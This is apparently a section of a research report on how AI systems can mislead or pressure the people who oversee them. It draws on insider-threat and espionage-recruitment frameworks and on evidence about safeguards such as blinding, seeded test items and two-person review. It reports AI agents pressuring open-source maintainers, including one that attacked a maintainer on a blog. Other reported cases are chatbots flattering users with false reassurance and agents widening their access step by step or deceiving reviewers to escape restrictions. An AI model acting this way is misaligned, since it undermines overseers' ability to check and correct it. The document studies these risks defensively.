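None of the four attempts depended mainly on a deadline. The accounts that pressed Collin complained about delay, but they did so over weeks. This may be because open-source maintainers usually have no set time to respond. A company reviewer with a release due that afternoon may be easier to rush.

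We can't estimate from these cases how often such attempts succeed, because they became public only when somebody noticed them. An approval that nobody questioned would go unreported. Open-source projects also argue in public, while a company might handle a similar incident privately. The comparison covers one attack by humans, one by an agent in a test, and two by agents whose operators are unidentified, so it is better evidence of which checks can work than of how reliable they are.

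### Beyond code review

Raters are harder to target with a campaign like the one against Collin. In a simple comparison, a model can't send supporters or wear down a rater it knows nothing about. It can only influence the rater through its answer, for example with an expert tone or an invented source. But raters also have fewer ways to check the work. Demir could run the code, while a rater with ten minutes and an unfamiliar subject may have no way to verify the answer.

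Moderators may be easier to manipulate than code maintainers in some ways and harder in others. Someone with a language model could write many appeals or invent many users who vouch for an account. These users could do more harm than the supporter in the AISI case, because a moderator may have to decide who is behind an account, while a code maintainer could ignore the supporters and look at what the program did. But a moderator is usually anonymous to the user and spends very little time on each case, which makes it difficult to build up favours or threaten the moderator's reputation.

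Raters and appeal reviewers also have no outsider like Demir to raise objections. Anyone could read the proposed change to myNetwork and object to it before the maintainer decided. Outsiders don't see the two answers in front of a rater, and people who report a post generally don't see the appeal that restores it. A company can't count on a stranger like Demir, who happened to be job hunting, but it could arrange for a second person to look.

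Mistakes in code are also often easier to undo than the effects of misled ratings. The Anaconda team could reverse one change, although it couldn't recall the version already released. If a developer has trained a model on thousands of misled ratings, deleting them from the data doesn't undo what the model learned from them.

The XZ case may be most relevant to someone who works with the same coding agent every day. After months of good work, it is natural to stop checking the agent's small actions and grant it a standing permission. The agent's record is real evidence that it does ordinary tasks well, as Jia Tan's was. But it is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave on an unusual task where a harmful shortcut would help it succeed, and the standing permission lets the agent take that shortcut without anyone's approval.

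## Insider-threat frameworks applied to raters and reviewers

A reviewer who grants a coding agent a standing permission is using authority that the company gave them. Security specialists have studied people in this position for decades, mostly because some of them turned out to be spies or saboteurs. An *insider threat* is the possibility that someone with authorised access will harm the organisation that gave it to them. *Defining Insider Threats*, a web page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so its definition covers a reviewer whom an agent has fooled as well as one who intends harm.

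### Malicious, negligent and unwitting insiders

A *malicious insider* intends harm, usually for personal gain or because of a grievance. A *negligent insider* knows the rules and ignores them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door. An *unwitting insider*, like the XZ Utils maintainer Lasse Collin, causes harm by mistake. CISA calls such harm "accidental" and groups opening an infected email attachment with sending a document to a mistyped address. The two differ because a person or model that deceived one employee can adapt to the company's response and try again with a better message.

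Researchers at the CERT Division, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, have studied deceived insiders more closely. In *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (2014), Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues define an unintentional insider as an employee, contractor or business partner with authorised access who, without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or makes serious later harm much more likely. This definition can include raters, many of whom work for contractors. It also covers delayed harm, which is relevant because a wrong rating hurts nobody until a developer uses it.

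The line between deception and negligence is harder to draw. A rater who looks up a citation and finds a convincing fake is unwitting, while one who never looks it up is negligent by CISA's definition, even if checking would take ten minutes and her employer pays for five. Many of the testers who approved Anthropic's dangerous command would also count as negligent. But when so many people make the same mistake, the design of the task is a more likely cause than individual negligence.

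Infosecurity Magazine reports that CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on September 9, 2026, adding material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that the guide doesn't cover risks from AI systems that have their own access to a company's network. The guide seems to address outsiders who use AI to fool staff. A coding agent that misleads its reviewer is a different problem, because the company installed the agent and told the reviewer to work with it.

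### A contract rater on the critical path

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, try to explain how a troubled employee becomes dangerous. In their model, risk grows as four factors accumulate, roughly in this order: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and a poor organisational response. Very few employees ever go through all four, and good management can interrupt the progression.

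Suppose a contract rater earns $16 an hour, has ten minutes for each pair of answers, and has nobody to tell when she suspects the guidelines favour wrong answers.

Predispositions include psychiatric disorders, a history of breaking rules and ties to a hostile group. Shaw and Sellers write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This rater has none of these predispositions, but she can still approve a wrong answer because doing so isn't a hostile act. The closest equivalent to a predisposition would be a trait that makes her easier to deceive. Greitzer and colleagues cite research in which people who were more trusting or more obedient to authority fell for social engineering more often. Studies of age and gender gave inconsistent results.

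Stressors aggravate a person's existing weaknesses. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had a negative experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. Shaw and Sellers don't give the figure for colleagues who never spied, which could also be high, since most people eventually have a bad experience at work. A rater's stress comes from low pay and short time limits. Even if she isn't resentful, a heavy workload narrows her attention, and she may miss the one sentence that shows an answer is wrong.

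Concerning behaviours include arguments with colleagues, lateness and security violations. At this stage, the framework could lead managers to suspect the wrong person. Suppose the rater starts spending 15 minutes on difficult answers, disputes other raters' verdicts and complains about the guidelines. Her speed and agreement scores fall, and she looks like a problem employee on paper. The AI has instead misled a colleague, who always picks the more confident answer, meets his targets and attracts no attention.

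Shaw and Sellers include the employer's response because a bad one can make things worse. They describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and said his motive was the humiliating way its security staff had treated him. In a later summary for CREST, a British centre for security research, Shaw calls organisations' responses "often maladaptive".

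The rater's supervisor might respond to her complaint with a warning about speed, which would teach her to stop complaining. She probably won't sabotage anything, but she will choose whichever answer looks better, and the developer will treat the choice as her honest judgment. A few raters might start answering at random or leak confidential material out of anger, and the original model fits them well. For the rest, the model is useful mainly because it prompts a company to examine how it responded to the first warning sign.

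### What a recruiter can offer

The critical path describes how someone becomes willing to do harm, but intelligence services also need to know how an outsider can recruit that person. The traditional explanation is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) cites a study of 104 Americans caught spying between 1947 and 1989. The share who said they spied for money rose from 47% in the earlier decades to 74% in the 1980s.

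| Motive | What a human recruiter can do | What a model can do with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay, as Moscow paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames an estimated $2.7 million | Promise money, but not deliver it |
| Ideology | Appeal to a cause the person believes in | Make the same appeal |
| Coercion | Threaten to expose a real secret | Threaten, but not carry out the threat |
| Ego | Praise someone who feels undervalued | Give the same praise |

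Text alone can therefore appeal fully to a person's ideology and ego, but it can use money and coercion only to the extent that the person believes a promise or threat. An agent with tools has more options. The one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh needed only a blog to put real pressure on him.

Burkett warns CIA officers against coercion because it produces resentful spies who do as little as they can. This is not very reassuring for oversight, because a spy has to keep stealing secrets for years, whereas a reviewer under pressure may only have to click "approve" once. A model also doesn't need to turn the reviewer into a traitor. Spies need a strong reason to risk prison or death, but a reviewer who believes a change is safe will approve it as part of the job.

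MICE can miss much of what happens even when someone spies for money. In 1985, Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, planning to sell information once, for $50,000, to avoid bankruptcy. KGB officer Victor Cherkashin told him that the KGB was mainly concerned with his safety and could protect him only if it knew who might inform on him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union. An AI agent that asks for wider access to protect a reviewer's data is making a similar request, although an honest agent might ask for the same access and be right that it is needed.

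Burkett proposes replacing MICE with RASCLS, which stands for Cialdini's principles of influence: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Several of these appeared in the attacks on open-source maintainers. Liking and commitment seem especially relevant to someone who works with the same agent every day.

A *case officer*, who recruits and manages spies, tries to become one of the few people who seem to understand the potential spy. Burkett recommends flattery and a show of shared interests. A model can be just as attentive without trying to recruit anyone, because users often reward attentiveness. The reviewer may then feel that refusing the model would be unfair to a helpful colleague.

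Commitment works because people want to act consistently with what they have already done. A case officer may first ask for something almost harmless, such as an office's internal phone directory, and later use that favour as a reason to ask for secrets. A coding agent's requests can grow in the same way. A reviewer who has let it read a folder and then edit the files may feel that letting it delete some of them is a small step, even if they would have refused that request at the start. This can happen without the agent planning it, since many ordinary projects begin with reading files and end with changing them.

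Greitzer and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Once people commit to a course of action, they pay more attention to evidence that supports it and less to evidence against it. The action then looks more attractive, so they go further and become more committed. For a reviewer, approving a plan could begin the loop, and each passing test could strengthen it while the reviewer overlooks a strange line in the log. The researchers present the loop as a qualitative model and don't estimate its strength.

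The evidence for RASCLS is also limited. Burkett relies on espionage cases and experiments on everyday persuasion, neither of which can show whether officers trained in RASCLS recruit better than those trained in MICE.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine was an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory or hateful language. Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post reported in June 2022 that he had come to believe it was sentient.

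Lemoine presented his evidence to Google, whose executives examined and rejected the claim. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. The company put him on paid leave for breaching its confidentiality policy. He then published an edited conversation with the model, and Google dismissed him in July.

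The argument that LaMDA manipulated Lemoine starts with its training. Google had crowdworkers rate whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, among other qualities, and tuned the model on those ratings. A vivid reply about loneliness can score well whether or not the model feels anything. If training favoured such replies because people found them engaging, and the replies moved Lemoine by arousing sympathy that the evidence didn't justify, they could count as manipulation even though nobody intended it.

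But Lemoine's questions also led the model. In the published conversation, he said he assumed LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that the model had given her the answer she wanted. LaMDA seems to have been agreeing with whoever was asking rather than trying to convert anyone, and nobody has shown that it had a goal that Lemoine's actions served. Lemoine also gave his reasons openly, let colleagues challenge them, and said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist.

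"Unintended misleading" seems the better description, if the model misled him at all. There is no agreed test for sentience, so his belief can't be checked. The conversation was weak evidence either way, because the same model would also generate text denying that it was a person.

Lemoine fits the insider categories badly. He knew he was sharing confidential material, so he wasn't an unwitting insider, but he seems to have wanted to protect the model rather than to get money or revenge. The closest MICE motive is ideology, though no one recruited him. A company that treats someone like him purely as a security threat may discourage employees from reporting real dangers.

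The best-known later cases involve ordinary users. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times described Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He became convinced that he had discovered mathematics that could break internet encryption, and wrote to security agencies to warn them. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. Google's Gemini, which had not taken part in the long conversation, told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real. Brooks had no insider access, but a reviewer could make the same mistake by asking an agent to confirm its own work.

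That month OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users objected that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some had built their work around it and others had become attached to it. Users' attachment probably helped reverse the company's decision about which model to run, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o tried to bring this about.

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe another paid overseer who sided with a model against an employer. The open-source maintainers whom agents pressured in 2026 were still doing their jobs, including the one who reportedly gave in.

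### A recruiter who reaches everyone

Human recruiters have to find their targets. In the cycle Burkett describes, a case officer identifies someone with useful access, assesses that person and develops a relationship before recruiting them. A model can skip the search because the company assigns people to judge its work. Specialists in espionage have started to consider AI as a recruiter too. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), has a section on AI in the recruitment cycle and another on deception, influence and scalability. The report is about intelligence work, not a company's supervision of its own AI.

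A human recruiter also risks exposure with every new target. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance that the target reports it, and that a single report ends the operation. The chance of succeeding before anyone reports the recruiter is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3

Now suppose a model gives 1,000 raters an equally persuasive wrong answer, with the same chances of acceptance and reporting. On average, 50 raters accept it and 100 report it. If the company treats each report as an isolated complaint, the model keeps running and all 50 wrong ratings may enter the training data. But if somebody compares the reports, 100 complaints about the same kind of answer are much easier to notice than one complaint about a suspicious stranger.

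These averages also don't show how much the results could vary. Raters tend to make the same mistakes, so nearly all of them might accept a wrong answer to one question and reject a wrong answer to another. Requiring two approvals or rotating reviewers is a standard precaution against a corrupt employee, but it helps less when the same text misleads everyone.

The frameworks also rest on past cases that people study because something went wrong. Greitzer and colleagues analysed 28 incidents, and a longer CERT report, *Unintentional Insider Threats*, describes them in full. They found 25 of these in news articles, and most summaries gave too little detail to show whether company policies had contributed. Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will become a harmful insider is "not well established".

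Hostile insiders are so rare that even a warning sign most of them show identifies them poorly. In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for behaviour such as lateness or arguments with coworkers. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees will commit a hostile act, and a fifth of the others are sometimes late or argumentative. A search for such behaviour would flag 8 future offenders and 1,998 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 250 would be a threat.

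Screening reviewers fails as a defense against misleading text because too many people are susceptible to it. A company that removed everyone who might approve a dangerous command after a long run of harmless ones might have very few reviewers left.

Screening can also shift the blame for a badly designed task onto the raters or reviewers who do it. Greitzer and colleagues found that research on insider threats and cybersecurity rarely mentioned workload or management, although safety researchers treat both as important causes of error. They suggest that personality profiles might identify employees at higher risk, and they call training and awareness an organisation's most powerful tools against social engineering. In one of their cases, however, employees who had been trained extensively after an earlier attack still fell for a fake email about staff benefits. Similar training also would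 not give raters more time to check answers.

The frameworks don't require companies to blame individuals. Greitzer and colleagues' first recommendation is that employers reduce stress by limiting time pressure and managing workloads, and Shaw and Sellers include the employer's response in their model. But a company can buy a training course or a risk score without changing its targets, so it may adopt only those parts.

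Some security specialists count AI agents themselves as insiders. Rex Booth, head of information security at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that the category now includes "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". SailPoint sells software for managing such accounts, so it benefits from this view, but the description suits a coding agent well, since the agent has authorised access, often with broad permissions, and can exceed its instructions while appearing to do normal work.

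The early stages of the critical path, such as family history and financial stress, make little sense for software. The parts about warning signs and the employer's response are easier to transfer. Shaw and Sellers report that in a study of attacks on computer systems in the financial sector, other people knew something specific about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. A company can log every command an agent runs and search the log for earlier attempts to exceed its permissions. The agent's written reasoning is a less reliable source, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5 kept insisting that it was in a simulation.

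## Safeguards in the task and the workplace

An agent's explanation of its work may be wrong, so overseers can check a log of its commands to see what it actually did. For a single verdict, they can likewise check the result instead of the explanation. Employers can also change when overseers see the AI's assessment, how long they have to decide and who else must approve.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
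|---|---|---|
| Checking results | Convincing text about faulty work | Time, and some questions have no test |
| Recording a judgment first | Going along with the AI | Time, and people dislike it |
| Hiding arguments or identity | Persuasive text, reputation, loyalty | Lost information |
| Labelling AI text | Mistaking a model for a person | Little, but authors must cooperate |
| Seeded items | Rare problems and unmeasured errors | Work spent on fake cases |
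| Time limits, breaks, rotation | Fatigue, haste, attachment to one agent | More staff |
| Escalation without penalty | Guessing when unsure | Expert time |
| Two-person approval | One person's mistake | Double the labour, more false rejections |

### Results and first judgments

A reviewer can check results directly by running a test, listing the files that a command would delete or opening a cited source. Misleading text can't change what such a check finds, which is why Sinan Can Demir could confirm that the change to myNetwork contained malware. Explanations can still help if they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. A reviewer could therefore ask an agent for a test that fails without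 its change, and ignore its general assurances.

In the disputed RLHF experiment, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, so reviewers need tests that cover unusual inputs and that the agent hasn't seen. Checking also takes time, and a rater who has ten minutes and spends two on each of five cited sources has none left to compare the answers. Tests also can't settle questions of judgment, such as what a farming cooperative should count as productivity.

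For questions like that, overseers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three kinds on 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, or had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

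| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success on the meals the AI got wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. An overseer whose job is to catch errors should usually accept that loss. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

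People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses review tools by asking its staff which they prefer may therefore choose badly.

Later results are mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate towards the AI's, typically from 20 to 30, for example, if the AI estimated 40. They moved whether or not the AI's estimate was better, and they moved further under time pressure. Most analysts in the coin-toss trial who had already taken a side also gave it up when the agent disagreed, which suggests that writing down a judgment makes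 people form one but doesn't stop them from abandoning it.

Recording a reviewer's judgment before they see the AI's advice is also useful when the advice sways them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a standard experimental design in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then decide, so that researchers can calculate how much the advice moved them. An employer could collect the same data. If a reviewer meant to reject a change but approved it after reading the agent's explanation, the explanation may have been good or misleading. A colleague could check that small set of cases.

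A more specific prompt may work better for plans. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. One prompt asked them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and another asked how the outcome would change if a key step were different. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Combining the two prompts seemed to be no better and possibly worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide. A question about assumptions seems well suited to hidden choices like the productivity measure in the coin-toss trial. (Asking moderators whether a claim is accurate is a similar prompt, aimed at the effect of repetition.)

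### Hiding the author and labelling the text

The best data on hiding one person's view from another come from breast screening. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests, and some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had found nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of the women whether or not they could see the decision.

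That last result is mildly reassuring about approvals, since seeing a colleague's all-clear didn't make readers less likely to object. But an all-clear is the normal verdict in screening, and it doesn't come with an argument.

Hiding the decision had no clear effect on how many cancers the centres found. A slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer when the decision was hidden (22.1% compared with 20.6%), but each centre had its own practice, and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their decisions. First readers had no earlier decision to influence them, so the groups must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The Dutch programme had no third opinion to settle disagreements,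 which may explain why blinding mattered more there.

A blinding rule also needs software that enforces it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the UK let the second reader choose to see the first reader's decision.

For AI work, the equivalent is to show the reviewer a code change without the agent's explanation. But explanations often help, as ChatGPT's did in the fact-checking experiment when its verdict was right, so it seems better to delay the explanation until the reviewer has looked at the change and recorded an opinion than to remove it altogether.

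Hiding which agent or contributor made a request should reduce the influence of loyalty, flattery and a good track record. But reviewers sometimes have to judge who is asking. Lasse Collin's harmful decision about XZ Utils was whom to trust with control, and a request for control would have made no sense without a name. Companies can also hide the reviewer's identity from the agent. An agent that doesn't know who refused its request can't research that person and attack them by name, as one did to Scott Shambaugh. This would be hard for open-source projects, which discuss changes in public.

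Labeling AI-generated text gives the overseer more information about its author. Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required people and companies that deploy AI to disclose certain generated content, and generative systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply with the new transparency rules (DLA Piper, 2026).

Labels have had small measured effects. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated the same advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but were just as accurate and relied on the advice just as much. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one person in four noticed that an AI was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the steering. Raters and users of coding agents already know that a model wrote the text. Moderators have more to gain, since a label could show that a hundred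 appeals came from the same kind of source, but someone who invents supporters won't label them as AI.

A warning about a particular message may work better than a general label. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that monitors a conversation with an AI and warns the user when it detects a manipulative tactic. They tested it on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that came with such tactics. With warnings at the moment of detection, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which didn't differ clearly from either of the other two figures. Briefing people in advance had no significant effect.

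These estimates are rough because each group had about 30 people, but the warnings changed behaviour without making people noticeably better at spotting tactics. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the sycophantic messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them.

### Measuring errors and leaving time to find them

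Seeded items let employers estimate how many harmful items their overseers approve and see which errors they miss. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff went through a simulated drug administration with planted errors and hazards. They caught or avoided a median of 6 out of 8, but only 55% noticed the patient's documented allergy, which an average score would not have shown.

The estimate needs a fair number of items. If an overseer approves a share f of n harmful seeded items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

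1.96 × √( f(1 − f) / n )

At a false approval rate of 20%, 50 seeded items give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 200 give about 5.5. A reviewer who handles 100 requests a day, two of them seeded, would need 25 working days to see 50. Pooling a team's results is faster, but it can hide one person who approves everything.

Seeding may also improve attention, because it makes bad items less rare. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is harmful. If approving a harmful request is as bad as rejecting a harmless one, a sensible reviewer should reject a request only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely to appear in a harmful request as in a harmless one. If seeded harmful requests make up 2% of the queue and the reviewer treats them as real, that threshold falls to about 47 times. Seeding would take up 2% of the reviewer's time and cause some extra false rejections.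 These figures are calculated, and an employer would have to test whether tired people behave that way.

Seeded items must resemble the threat, so a company worried about misleading text needs some flawed items with polished explanations. It also needs good items, since otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Penalising reviewers for missing a seeded item is risky because it gives them a reason to learn to recognise tests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers' training, where mistakes have no consequences for them, include cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

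The evidence for workload limits is less direct. People in the pathology study relied more on the AI under time pressure, which suggests that longer time limits would reduce deference. At $16 an hour, though, giving raters 30 minutes per task instead of 15 adds $4 in wages per task, or $40,000 for 10,000 tasks. Extra time also helps only if people spend it checking. A developer could instead allow more time only for answers with many factual claims.

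Breaks address the fall in attention that Norman Mackworth found in people watching a dial. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that a job can be so uneventful that a normal person can't help letting their mind wander, so telling them to concentrate is pointless. Whether breaks reduce errors in reading tasks is less certain. The trial behind Cooper's screening data originally tested a related idea. Its two readers went through a batch in opposite orders so that they wouldn't both be tired for the same cases, but this made no clear difference to the number of cancers they found. Limits on exposure to disturbing material are worth having for moderators' health, even if they do little for accuracy.

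Rotating reviewers between agents or projects weakens the loyalty and habits they develop around a familiar agent. It also means that no reviewer has to face a persistent agent alone. But rotation can help the agent by putting a rejected request before a new reviewer, so the record of earlier refusals has to accompany the request.

Overseers also need an acceptable way to say that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who see an AI's advice become less willing to withhold judgment, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. Financial incentives made people more willing to withhold judgment, with or without the advice. The accuracy bonus in the emissions experiment failed, but incentives helped here, perhaps because people can admit uncertainty without any extra knowledge.

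An employer can easily undo this by measuring speed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the AI should not hurt a person's career where throughput is measured, and the same should apply to passing a case to someone else. Colleagues can also discourage people from passing cases on. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 publications, describes junior nurses who hesitated to ask senior ones for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. If a team handles 1,000 items a day and escalates 5% of them, at ten minutes each, the escalated cases take one expert a little over eight hours, or a full working day.

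### A second reviewer

Two-person approval is the traditional protection against one person's mistake. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad items, and an item goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the errors correlate, the share is higher. With a miss rate m for each reviewer and a correlation ρ between their errors,

P(both miss) = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

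| Correlation between errors | Bad items that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

If two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair lets through three times as many bad items as it would if their errors were independent, because the second reviewer misses 60% of the bad items that the first one missed.

Reviewers' errors can be correlated even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose a third of bad items come with a persuasive explanation that fools 60% of reviewers, while the rest fool nobody. Each reviewer then misses a third of 60%, or 20%, of bad items. Two reviewers both miss a third of 60% × 60%, or 12%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because both read the same text. Adding a third reviewer who also reads it would reduce the share of bad items that everyone misses only to 7.2%, compared with 0.8% if all three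 made independent errors.

Now suppose the second reviewer doesn't see the explanation and misses 20% of each kind of bad item. The pair then misses 4% of all bad items (1/3 × 60% × 20%). Even if working without the explanation raises that reviewer's miss rate to 30%, the pair misses only 6%. A second reviewer who is worse at the job but reads different evidence can therefore be the better choice. The same reasoning applies to an AI critic that reads an agent's explanation before judging the agent's work.

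Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines, and their experience shows how hard it is to keep the two checks independent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. In 92.5% of those cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent.

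The required checks had no clear association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference; 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21). When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). They may have picked the doses that worried them and paid more attention, but careful nurses may also have been more likely to choose to check. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

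A nurse quoted in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained not repeating the whole process every time by saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That study calls the second signature "performative at best". Reviewers who approve the same agent's requests every day could easily reason the same way. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* says that a second check can also spread responsibility, so that each person relies on the other. It cites an older comparison in which double checks had a modest benefit, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses compared with 2.98 for single checks.

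More training won't help if nobody has time to be the second checker. Zhao and colleagues describe a Malaysian neonatal unit where nurses' compliance with one double-checking step fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after retraining, largely because a second nurse was hard to find. In an American children's hospital, staff built the check into a pause they already took before each procedure. Compliance rose from 0% to 90%, and staff caught four programming errors in infusion pumps.

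A second reviewer who works independently can catch problems the first one misses. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, one reader found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms, and a second reader who couldn't see the first one's decisions found another 82. The second reader also recalled 612 more women, most of whom didn't have cancer. Similarly, a second reviewer of AI output can wrongly block good work. Zhao and colleagues recommend targeting double checks at higher-risk situations, which for a coding agent might mean deletions in production systems but not edits to a draft.

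### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to reduce the risks of systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain systems used in education or criminal proceedings. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

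The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law has been in force since July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

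*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) identifies three weaknesses in the Act's rule on automation bias. The rule requires only that overseers can be aware of the bias, which may not protect them from it. It places the duty on the provider, although the organisation using the system decides on workloads and targets. (The Act separately requires that organisation to assign competent people.) The rule is also hard to enforce, because showing that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing the correct decision.

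Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised at a distance, before anyone acts on it. They must do so separately, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters, given how few of the nurses' checks were independent.

Few of the overseers discussed so far would benefit from these rules. Comparing chatbot answers or approving an agent's commands doesn't by itself make a system high-risk, and ordinary content moderation doesn't seem to either.

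The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses the problem more directly because it covers the models themselves. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires providers that sign it to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and assess it again. Companies may show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026.

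The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes a definition of harmful manipulation that covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This would include an executive deciding whether to release a model but probably not a contract rater, although thousands of raters together decide what a model learns. The word "strategic" may also exclude a confident tone that a model learned from ratings without anyone planning it. An agent that deceives its reviewer to escape a restriction might fall under loss of control instead.

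### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

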